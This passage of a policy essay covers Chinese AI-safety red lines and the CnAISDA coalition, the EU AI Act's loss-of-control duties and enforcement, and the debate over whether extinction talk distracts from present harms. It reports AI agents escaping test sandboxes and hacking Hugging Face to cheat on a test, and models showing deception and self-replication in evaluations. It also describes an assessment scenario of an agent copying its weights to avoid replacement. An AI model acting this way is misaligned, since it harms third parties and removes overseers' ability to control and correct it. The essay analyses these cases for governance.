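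Advisers have to make their proposals fit what the leadership already wants. Chinese policy advisers often repeat an old Party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. That view is compatible with more money for safety research but not with a halt to training.

### Red lines in Beijing and a statement in Shanghai

Yao is also one of the main conveners of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where senior Chinese and Western scientists meet and sign joint statements. The first meeting took place in England in October 2023. At the second, in Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on five "red lines" that no AI system should cross:

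- copying or improving itself without explicit human approval and help;
- taking actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially helping anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- carrying out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm;
- consistently misleading its designers or regulators about its ability or likelihood to cross any of the other lines.

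The signatories included academics and Zhang Peng, head of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. The statement's lines are specific enough to test against events, but applying them takes a lot of judgement. OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack by themselves in 2026, and in August of that year the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around a British government testing sandbox, according to The Straits Times. The statement does not assign anyone to decide whether the harm from OpenAI's attack was "serious".

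The Shanghai statement of July 2025, which Hinton and Yao both signed, focused more on verification. It called on governments to require developers to give safety assurances before deployment, and to agree on red lines that others could check. It also called for research into systems that are safe by design, because testing a finished model may not reveal deception.

Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, has run a separate channel. Her centre at Tsinghua, CISS, has held a dialogue on AI and national security with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, since October 2019. CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) notes that the two governments agreed in May 2026 to start an official dialogue. The unofficial talks gave both sides people who knew the subject, but the two presidents decided whether to talk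 officially.

### A safety institute without staff

When Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, several of these scientists wanted a Chinese one. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) use dozens of interviews to trace what happened next. Chinese panellists at a Beijing conference in June 2024 welcomed the idea in public. The Central Committee's call for an AI safety supervision system a month later encouraged them. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then set up institutions, and websites appeared claiming to represent the national institute.

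The government avoided choosing one institution over the others. Instead, existing bodies including Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy and CAICT formed a coalition, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), and presented it alongside a Paris summit in February 2025. Fu Ying is its main public spokesperson, and its leaders include Yao, Xue, Zeng, Zhou Bowen and CAICT's Wei Kai. Its Chinese name puts development before safety, the reverse of the English.

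Britain's institute began with about £50 million a year and over 100 full-time staff, and it tests models itself. In 2025 CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. Some of its members test models, but the association itself does not. It has no power to demand access to a model or delay a release. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission has confirmed that the government backs the association but did not make clear who supervises it.

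Singer and colleagues think the government backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in international discussions, while the scientists involved are sincerely worried about catastrophe. These motives are compatible as long as the association's work is mostly diplomatic, but would conflict if its leaders asked for compulsory tests of Chinese models. Its leaders also disagree with some of their foreign allies. In an article on the launch, Fu defended open-weight models against Bengio's warnings, arguing that more people can find flaws in a model that anyone can inspect.

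### The Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow and red lines

The most detailed Chinese method for deciding when a model is too dangerous is the risk management framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory published with Concordia AI in July 2025. It sets a yellow line, which is an early-warning indicator, and a red line, which marks a risk that the laboratory considers intolerable. Below the yellow line, a developer can release a model normally and keep monitoring it. Between the lines, the model needs stronger safeguards and a restricted release. Beyond the red line, the developer should suspend deployment, development or both. The assessment covers what the model can do, where people will use it, and who or what might cause harm with it.

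The laboratory tested Chinese and foreign models this way the same month. None crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, and some reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, crossed it for self-replication or deception. No model reached the yellow line for uncontrolled AI research. The results are more than a year old, and AI has since begun to do a good deal of the research at leading companies, so the tests need repeating, especially the one for uncontrolled AI research.

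The laboratory ran some of the tests with software from Britain's institute, which makes Chinese and British results easier to compare. The framework goes further than most Chinese companies have. AI Frontiers found in 2025 that no Chinese signatory of the safety commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit had fulfilled them. A company that ignores the Shanghai lines faces no penalty.

### AGI with a body

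Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, finds that Chinese researchers tend to expect AGI to emerge slowly, from machines that learn by acting in the physical world. American researchers more often imagine it emerging suddenly inside a data centre, as AI writes better AI. Qian suspects that researchers in each country expect AGI to come from what their country already has. China has a deep supply chain for robots but too few advanced chips, while the United States has plenty of chips but a weak supply chain for robots.

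If Chinese researchers are right, people would have more time to correct mistakes, because a robot's failures are visible and factories cannot build robots as fast as computers copy software. The danger would be more like that of cars or industrial machinery, which governments know how to license and recall. But a misaligned system that controlled many robots could do harm without first persuading or hacking anyone, and a regulator watching factories might miss a rapid advance in software.

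The expectation also fits the Party's theory of technology. In June 2026 Yang Jianlei wrote in *Hongqi Wengao*, a sister journal of *Qiushi*, that AI is an instrument of production with no independent consciousness, and that panic about machines replacing people comes from not understanding it. But a system doesn't need to be conscious to evade a shutdown, so his argument does little to address the scientists' worry.

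The contrast between the two countries is also easy to exaggerate. Gao's paper described a software intelligence explosion in 2021. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu has since said it wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Chinese companies may be starting to accept the faster scenario while officials still plan for the slower one.

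### Did officials take the scientists' advice?

Several official phrases resemble things the scientists said first. None of the resemblances proves influence, and each has at least one other possible explanation.

| Scientists' proposal or warning | Later official position | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Keep AI always under human control (Xue's committee, 2021) | Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative uses nearly the same words in October 2023 | The Party wants to control technology anyway |
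| AGI could improve itself and set off an intelligence explosion (Gao, 2021) | TC260 warns of a "leap" in 2025; *Qiushi* warns of an "intelligence explosion" in November 2026 | Foreign research; the incidents of 2026 |
| Set early-warning thresholds for catastrophic AI (CnAISDA, February 2025) | The Politburo calls for risk warning and emergency response in April 2025 | Standard language of Chinese disaster management |
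| Spend a third of AI research budgets on safety (Yao and Xue, 2023) | No such requirement | |
| Pause training of the largest models (Zeng and Huang, 2023) | The foreign ministry calls slowdown proposals "fearmongering" in September 2026 | |

The phrase about human control is the strongest evidence that the scientists influenced policy. Xue advised the government, his committee belonged to a ministry, and Xi used the wording two years later. Yet Chinese leaders had been calling for "controllable" AI for years, and Sheehan thinks they mostly meant national control over the technology. The scientists may have given the leadership better wording for something it already wanted.

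The Politburo's wording is weaker evidence. The Central Committee's decision of July 2024 had already called for monitoring and early warning of biological hazards, in the same passage as its call for AI safety supervision. An official could have written the 2025 text by applying that wording to AI, without reading anything from CnAISDA. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) offers a broader explanation: Beijing shifts between control and growth depending on how strong it thinks its technology and economy are. The April session came three months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled American ones, so leaders may have felt secure enough to discuss risks.

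Incidents clearly affected the language used in 2026. On 24 July, three days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-ins, a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website said that something people had long feared had finally happened. It cited Bostrom, Hinton, Elon Musk and the sceptic Yann LeCun, but no Chinese scientist. It took Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of complete loss of control from a talk he gave in Shanghai in 2025, the same week as the scientists' dialogue there, so Chinese scientists could still have had an indirect role. The *Qiushi* article that followed in November did not call for a slowdown, jacquesthibs notes.

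The last two rows of the table are the strongest evidence against the claim that the scientists have influence, because they contain the proposals that would have burdened Chinese companies. Officials have adopted the scientists' descriptions of the danger much more readily than any remedy that would slow development. The scientists have probably affected which risks official bodies study and how those bodies describe them, which is an achievement for people who cannot campaign.

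Chan (2026), in *How China became climate-pilled*, argues that Chinese policymakers have to see AI safety as a domestic priority rather than a foreign demand, as they came to see climate change in the late 2000s. A serious incident at a Chinese laboratory could change their view faster than another joint statement with Western scientists. Singer and colleagues expect that such an incident would quickly turn official attention from innovation back to risk, and the scientists' tests and the lawyers' drafts would then be ready to use.

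## The EU's approach of treating loss of control as one legal risk among several

The EU has had a complete AI law, the AI Act, since August 2024, while legal scholars in China have drafted such laws without knowing whether the Communist Party wants one. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risk of losing control of them, along with risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. This duty applies whether or not a developer believes AI could cause human extinction.

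### AI as a product

The EU regulates AI much as it regulates lifts and toys. The law scholar Nathalie Smuha, in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, describes the AI Act as product-safety law whose requirements grow stricter as the risk rises. The European Commission sorts AI systems into four groups. The Act bans a few practices, such as detecting employees' emotions except for medical or safety reasons. High-risk systems, such as some used in border control, must meet safety requirements before they go into use. Chatbots and deepfakes need a label. All other systems carry no duties, and the Commission estimated when it drafted the law that these would make up 85% of AI systems.

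A general-purpose model fits none of these groups well, because the same model can write birthday poems and assess asylum claims. The Act therefore has a separate chapter for such models, with the heaviest duties on those that pose "systemic risk". The legal definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, requires the risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and to have a significant impact on the EU market. That impact must result from the models' reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

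This design let politicians agree on a law without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe was, because the Act makes developers estimate this. That is a reasonable answer to Gavin Newsom's worry about regulating without evidence, since it requires the companies with the best access to the evidence to examine it. The drawback is that developers assess loss of control by the same procedure as a cyberattack, although victims of most cyberattacks can recover and their losses can be measured.

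### How the concern entered the Act

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The draft classified AI by use, so software for screening job applicants counted as high-risk and a spam filter did not. It did not cover general-purpose models, and Smuha recounts that legislators added them as generative AI spread.

National governments, which share lawmaking with the European Parliament, agreed their position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They left most of the detail on general-purpose AI systems for the Commission to settle later. These systems were a much more prominent subject by June 2023, when the Parliament adopted its own position. The Parliament wanted developers of "foundation models" to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. It did not list loss of control among these risks,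 but it did ask for "corrigibility", which in alignment research means that a system does not resist human correction.

On 13 September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, read the extinction statement aloud to the Parliament in her annual State of the Union speech. She wanted legislators to adopt the Act quickly and proposed an international panel on AI similar to the one on climate change, but she did not ask for a new clause about extinction.

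The AI Act's wording on control came from two international texts of autumn 2023. In October the G7 countries published a code of conduct for AI developers, which mentioned models that copy themselves or train other models. Two days later, governments at the Bletchley Park summit signed a declaration that warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". China, the United States and the EU signed it. Recital 110 of the Act repeats both passages almost word for word, in a long list that also includes weapons, hacking, bias and disinformation. A recital explains the purpose of a law and helps courts interpret it, but it creates no duty by itself.

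In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to keep binding rules for foundation models out of the Act. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, both promising developers, opposed the rules. In a joint paper, the three governments argued that the risk lies in how people apply AI rather than in the technology, and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no penalties at first. This argument fits a law that classifies AI by use, and Newsom made a similar one when he vetoed California's SB 1047. But it does not address loss of control well, because a model that escapes its developer's control during testing has no application yet.

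Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after three days of talks. Under the deal, providers of all general-purpose models would have fairly light duties on documentation and copyright, and providers of the most capable models would also have safety duties. France, Germany and Italy did not get the binding rules removed, but a code became the usual way to comply with them.

### Which models count

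Under Article 51, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because no single test can establish that, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

For a typical language model, a rule of thumb gives the figure:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

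Parameters are the numbers that a model learns, and tokens are the words or fragments of words in its training text. For each token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. It then does roughly twice as much work to adjust the parameters, which brings the total to six operations. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens:

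6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

This is nearly four times the EU's threshold but well below California's 10²⁶, so the EU presumes systemic risk in a model too small for California's law. A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on the same text, would come to about 6.6 × 10²⁴ and fall outside the presumption. The rule of thumb covers only the first stage of training. The Act also counts fine-tuning and the computing used to generate artificial training data, which may put a smaller model over the threshold.

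A developer can challenge the presumption by trying to show that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientists. Article 51 also requires the Commission to update the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. The threshold has so far stayed at 10²⁵ operations and now covers many models that are no longer near the frontier. It is also less suited to loss of control, because computing power is a fair guide to what a model can do but little help in assessing misalignment, which concerns what a model tends to do.

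Once a model falls into this class, Article 55 imposes four duties on its developer:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including tests in which people deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those that stem from the model's development;
- track serious incidents and report them to the authorities;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and attack.

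### What the Code of Practice requires

Article 55 does not mention loss of control or explain how to assess a systemic risk. The Commission left both to a Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025. More than a thousand people and organisations commented on the drafts. Yoshua Bengio was one of the chairs for the safety and security chapter.

The first draft, in November 2024, listed six risks, including loss of control, large-scale discrimination and the automation of AI research. The third draft, in March 2025, cut the compulsory list to the four that remain in the final code: loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Automated AI research became part of loss of control. The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

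CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains how an assessment works (CSET, 2025). Suppose a company wants to release an agent that writes and runs software.

1. The company looks for sources of the risk. These include the agent's abilities, its tendencies (does it deceive its users?) and its circumstances, such as which tools it can reach and how closely people supervise it.
2. It writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. In one, the agent copies its weights to an outside server to avoid being replaced.
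3. It tests whether the agent can and would do each step, and combines the results with research, forecasts and records of past incidents.
4. It estimates how probable and how severe the harm is.
5. It compares the estimate with limits that it set in advance.
6. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It should release the agent only when every systemic risk is acceptable.

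Setting the limits in advance makes it harder for a company to decide shortly before launch that a worrying result is tolerable, but each company chooses its own limits. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) contrasts this with American aviation, where the regulator allows less than one catastrophic accident per billion flight hours. Aviation regulators have a long record of flights and crashes to work from, whereas a company estimating the probability that its agent escapes may do little better than guess.

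Outsiders can check some of this, because the code requires independent evaluators as well as company staff to test models. Companies must also file a first report on a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity. The public will see much less. AI Frontiers welcomed the requirement to publish summaries of the assessments, but CSET pointed out that companies must publish them only when a model may pose more risk than those already on the market, and only as far as publication helps to assess or reduce the risk.

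Signing the code is voluntary, but regulators will assume that a company following it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese company appeared on the Commission's first list of signatories. Article 55 still applies to companies that refuse, so Meta must assess the systemic risks of a model the size of its largest Llama and persuade the Commission that its own method is good enough.

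### The dispute over fundamental rights

When the drafters shortened the compulsory list, they moved discrimination to a second, optional list of risks. In late March 2025 several politicians who had negotiated the Act protested in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. They included members of the European Parliament and Carme Artigas, who had represented the national governments in the negotiations. They called it "dangerous, undemocratic" to use a code to narrow a law that elected legislators had agreed. Civil society groups made similar complaints.

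The legal text strongly supports the letter. The definition of systemic risk explicitly covers fundamental rights, and Recital 110 lists harmful bias alongside self-replication. The drafters can reply that the definition also requires the risk to be specific to the most advanced models, and a crude program for sorting job applications can discriminate without any advanced capability. On this view, discrimination should be dealt with under the Act's rules for high-risk systems. But the definition also refers to a model's reach, and a bias in a model with hundreds of millions of users affects far more people than the same bias in one employer's software.

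The final code is a partial concession. Signatories must look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but the four on the compulsory list are the only ones they must always assess. A company can therefore conclude that its model poses no systemic risk to rights and stop there, which it cannot do with loss of control. The shorter list probably helps get companies to take loss of control seriously, but the negotiators were right that it sets priorities that the Act does not.

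### The digital omnibus

The drafters' argument weakened in November 2025, when the Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems as part of the "digital omnibus", a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The delay could last up to 16 months for uses such as hiring and policing, and up to 12 months for AI inside products such as medical devices, because the technical standards companies needed were late. The Commission also wanted its AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, to supervise AI systems built on those models.

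The omnibus became law before enforcement began, and DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* now lists 2 August 2026 as the "original" date for most of the Act. The official text of 27 July 2026 includes the omnibus amendments but none to Article 51, so the 10²⁵ presumption remains. As a result, companies must already assess whether they could lose control of a frontier model, while many of the rules the Commission proposed in 2021 against biased hiring software do not yet apply.

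### Brussels starts to enforce

The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but for a year the Commission could not punish a company that ignored them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test models, require specific safeguards, and restrict a model's availability in the EU or recall it. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

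The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when these powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*).

The Commission used its powers for the first time in late August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission sent questions to some developers of the most advanced models, though Virkkunen would not name them. It asked how they protect their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model after release. Virkkunen said one purpose was to prevent people, or AI, from stealing a model. If a company does not answer, the Commission can ask again and then fine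 it.

In September the Commission sent two rather different messages. Von der Leyen used her 2026 State of the Union speech to call for pacing the development of frontier models (Euronews, *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026). In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Joana Soares (2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson who, when asked about Dario Amodei's plan for pacing, said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Both statements may be sincere. The Act gives the Commission power over particular models but no means of limiting how fast the whole industry improves them, so von der Leyen could only invite the companies to talk.

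On 9 October the European Commission convened a special meeting of the scientific panel to discuss loss-of-control incidents, recursive self-improvement and whether people can still monitor what models do. The same day, Virkkunen maintained that the existing rules were adequate to deal with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into other organisations' systems that summer. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. Its questions to developers included whether their models run in environments the models cannot break out of. In Dublin that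 day, Virkkunen said that AI must "remain under human direction, oversight and control", and Xi Jinping had said much the same in July.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or be delayed until January. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that officials would confirm only that they were assessing the companies' replies. The Commission has not yet fined anyone under the rules on general-purpose models.

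### Does the Act cover a model that nobody can buy?

The Commission's case depends on whether the AI Act applies to a model before its release. According to OpenAI's own technical report, cited in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the attack on Hugging Face. The Act regulates products, and several of its provisions exempt research. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a legal memo for Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) finds arguments both for and against applying the Act before release.

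| Provision | Content | Consequence for an unreleased model |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2(6) | Exempts models that exist solely for scientific research and development | Exempt if the company uses the model for nothing else |
| Article 2(8) | Exempts research, testing and development before release, but not "testing in real world conditions" | Exempt, unless an escape counts as real-world testing |
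| Article 3(63) | Leaves models used for research or prototyping before release out of the definition of a general-purpose model | Exempt |
| Recital 97 | Exempts some internal uses, but expects models with systemic risk always to carry their duties | Covered |
| Article 55(1)(b) | Includes risks that stem from a model's "development" | Covered, at least if the company later releases the model |

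The exemptions have a sensible purpose, since a university laboratory should not need a compliance department to try out an idea, and nobody can finish a risk assessment for a model that is still changing. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, interprets the law as covering only models on the EU market. In 2025, AI Frontiers assumed that the code had the same limit and called that limit a crucial gap for loss of control.

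The European Commission disagrees, and told Soares that the duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. It had already said in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that the exception for internal use does not cover models with systemic risk. Its *General FAQ* adds that internal use can count as placing a model on the market when that use is essential to a product or service for others. A company that relies on an unreleased model to build its next public one might meet that condition, which would bring at least some recursive self-improvement under the Act.

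The Commission's interpretation is fairly convincing for a model that eventually goes on sale, since an assessment that began on release day could not deal with risks from development. It is much weaker for a model that never leaves the company. Recital 97 supports the Commission, but a recital cannot override an article, and Article 2(8) explicitly exempts testing. The exception for real-world testing does not seem to cover an agent that gets onto the internet, because the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of an AI system outside the laboratory, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to leave.

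The Commission may find it easier to base its case on a different model. OpenAI described the internal model's role as the "broadest", which implies that other models took part, and the Commission could use one of them if it was on the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggested instead treating the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

The same uncertainty affects incident reporting. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack. But the Commission has acknowledged that the company did not file a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. If so, the AI Office could miss some of the best early evidence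 of loss of control.

Even a clear victory might change little inside the companies. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a developer threatened with removal from the market could say it had switched to a different model. He suggests that regulators spell out which safeguards they may require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the developer has fixed the problem. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the AI Office already has the legal powers but needs more money, expertise and political backing to use them. If the Commission fines OpenAI or Anthropic, the company can appeal to the EU's courts, and judges would have to decide how far the research exemption goes.

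## The objection that extinction talk distracts from present harms

The EU's code of practice requires companies to assess the risk of losing control of AI but makes assessing the risk of discrimination optional. Critics of extinction talk had been predicting that kind of outcome since 2023. Trump also dismisses warnings of extinction, calling them a hoax, but most of these critics want AI companies to be regulated more. Oldenburg and Papyshev credit the critics' scholarship with influencing the AI Act.

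The "distraction" objection combines three complaints, and a person can accept any of them while rejecting the others. The first is that extinction talk takes officials' attention away from people AI already harms. The second is that it lets AI companies define the problem. The third is that the evidence for loss of control is too weak to guide law.

### Officials' attention

In March 2023, days after the open letter calling for a pause, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and three co-authors replied that "fearmongering and AI hype" had overshadowed the letter's useful proposals. They wanted regulators to work on transparency, accountability and the exploitation of workers. That June an editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". European Digital Rights, a Brussels-based network of campaign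 groups, also concentrated on present harms, such as facial recognition and other surveillance, while legislators negotiated the AI Act.

The strongest form of the objection concerns officials' limited time and staff. John Kingdon found that officials can attend to only a few problems at a time, and the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began. Any measurable harm looks small beside human extinction, so officials could always put the remote danger first. People denied a benefit by faulty software also have less access to ministers than the heads of AI companies do.

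Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, all in the United States except for 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's capabilities, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

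The extinction headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. Participants thought these harms more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. The second experiment did show some sign of distraction, as people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests. The third and largest experiment found no such drop.

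This is good evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make the public forget about bias or job losses. It is much weaker evidence about officials, because a survey participant can give every danger a high score, while an official who assigns an expert to one problem takes that expert off another. Five headlines are also a weak substitute for years of lobbying. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, accepts the result for individuals but considers the effects on agendas, funding and regulators' attention unsettled.

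Government actions provide mixed evidence for this objection. The EU's code supports the critics, but the Commission cited late technical standards, not extinction risk, when it proposed postponing the rules on hiring software. In the United States, Biden's 2023 executive order covered both civil rights and AI that evades human control, and Trump revoked the whole order. State legislators introduced about 700 AI bills in 2024, and only a small minority concerned catastrophe. Chinese regulators spend most of their effort on content, which the Party treats as the more immediate concern, and this takes attention away from loss of control. Extinction talk may draw attention away from other harms when officials have to agree on a short list of risks, but there is little sign that it has done so across whole governments.

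### Companies' power to define the problem

The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, sees the concentration of AI in a few companies as the central problem. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that technology "prophets" present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep everyone safe from it. If officials accept this, they will turn for advice to the companies they are supposed to regulate.

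In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed*, the law professor Kate Klonick (2026) applied the argument to OpenAI's account of how its agents broke into Hugging Face, writing that "the apology doubles as an advertisement." She borrows the term "criti-hype" from the historian Lee Vinsel, who uses it for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims and so helps sell its products. On this view, the danger is choosing the wrong remedy. A kill switch would address a machine that is too powerful, but Klonick thinks the incident revealed a company that had disabled its own safeguards and built its test environment badly, with no outside oversight.

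Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024), a response to the first draft of the EU's code, had made a related complaint. The company observed that the risks listed in the draft resembled those in large developers' own safety policies. It called loss of control "a speculative notion without a clear definition or threat model". It worried more about ordinary failures on a huge scale, such as faulty AI-written code causing a global outage. Hugging Face had a commercial interest, because it hosts the work of many small developers who would struggle with the cost of compliance. OpenAI's agents attacked the company nineteen months later.

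*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the causal steps in this kind of argument. ChatGPT, rather than extinction talk, may have caused the surge of investment in AI, and the speed of development that followed may have caused the fear. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Casey Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, doubts that any publicity is worth the damage of admitting that a product attacked another company. He also points out that OpenAI can be responsible for its models without fully controlling them.

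The complaint about power is well founded when it concerns who decides which risks make the list. It cannot show that the risks are imaginary, because a company may profit from a true warning. It also applies much better to some remedies than to others, since few companies would invite a permanent ban on the systems they are trying to build.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

The most developed version of the complaint about evidence comes from the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so by "normal" they do not mean unimportant. They expect AI to change society over decades, because organisations adopt new tools slowly, and they expect people to stay in control.

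Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative risk", which they define as one whose probability might turn out to be zero once researchers know more. Their example is an asteroid that was given about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 until better measurements ruled it out. They doubt that misalignment will cause a catastrophe, because organisations test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with major ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible resorted to theft, its owners would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. A deceptive system might pass such tests, but they regard deception as an engineering problem. They would also rely on defences outside the model, such as better cybersecurity. If they are right, discrimination, job losses and mass surveillance are "far more important" than catastrophe.

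The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to creating a category of speculative risks and then giving it low priority. The asteroid example supports this objection, because astronomers responded to the 2% estimate by watching the asteroid more closely. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour more research, so the disagreement is over whether governments should restrict anything before that research is done. Some critics of AI reject Narayanan and Kapoor's position for a different reason. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, does not want people to accept AI as normal at all.

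### How good is the evidence?

In October 2026, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues graded the experiments behind the concern in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They took eight properties that could help an AI system escape control from theoretical work, then chose 19 influential studies of those properties. Three of the authors independently judged whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, covered the whole property and would hold outside the laboratory. A serious failure on any of these criteria made a study "speculative". Studies with moderate weaknesses could make a property "weakly" plausible or implausible, while a "highly" rating required good marks on at least two of the three criteria.

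| Property | Verdict | With stricter scoring | With more generous scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Agency (planning and acting independently) | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Reward hacking, self-preservation, persuasion, pursuit of the wrong goal outside training | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
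| Autonomous replication | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowledge of itself and its circumstances) | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |

Uuk and colleagues summarise this as "weakly plausible" evidence for loss of control. The phrase describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of losing control. Most of the studies found worrying behaviour, but often in contrived situations. In one, a model could avoid a shutdown only by doing something harmful, so it may just have been solving the puzzle it was given. No study scored well on whether its results would hold in real use. The verdict covers each property separately, because nobody has a tested model of how they combine.

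Uuk and Koivula are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter calling for a pause. Choosing influential studies also favours striking results. The affiliation and the selection method would both tend to make the evidence look stronger, so the modest verdict is more credible.

The review's policy advice partly supports both sides. It recommends that regulators keep funding better tests, independent evaluators and incident reporting, but not divert resources "from risks with stronger evidentiary foundations". More controversially, Uuk and colleagues want regulators to expect less evidence for loss of control than for simpler risks, partly because a fully realistic test of a dangerous ability could itself be irresponsible. That is a fair point about experiments, but it would be a poor basis for severe restrictions, since a claim that never has to meet the usual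 standard of evidence is also very hard to refute.

### What the summer of 2026 added

The review covers models available up to mid-2025, so it leaves out the break-in at Hugging Face. That incident supplies some of what the experiments lacked. The agents attacked a real company's systems to cheat on a test, which is a form of reward hacking. The incident also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about gradual trust, because the agents took access that nobody had given them.

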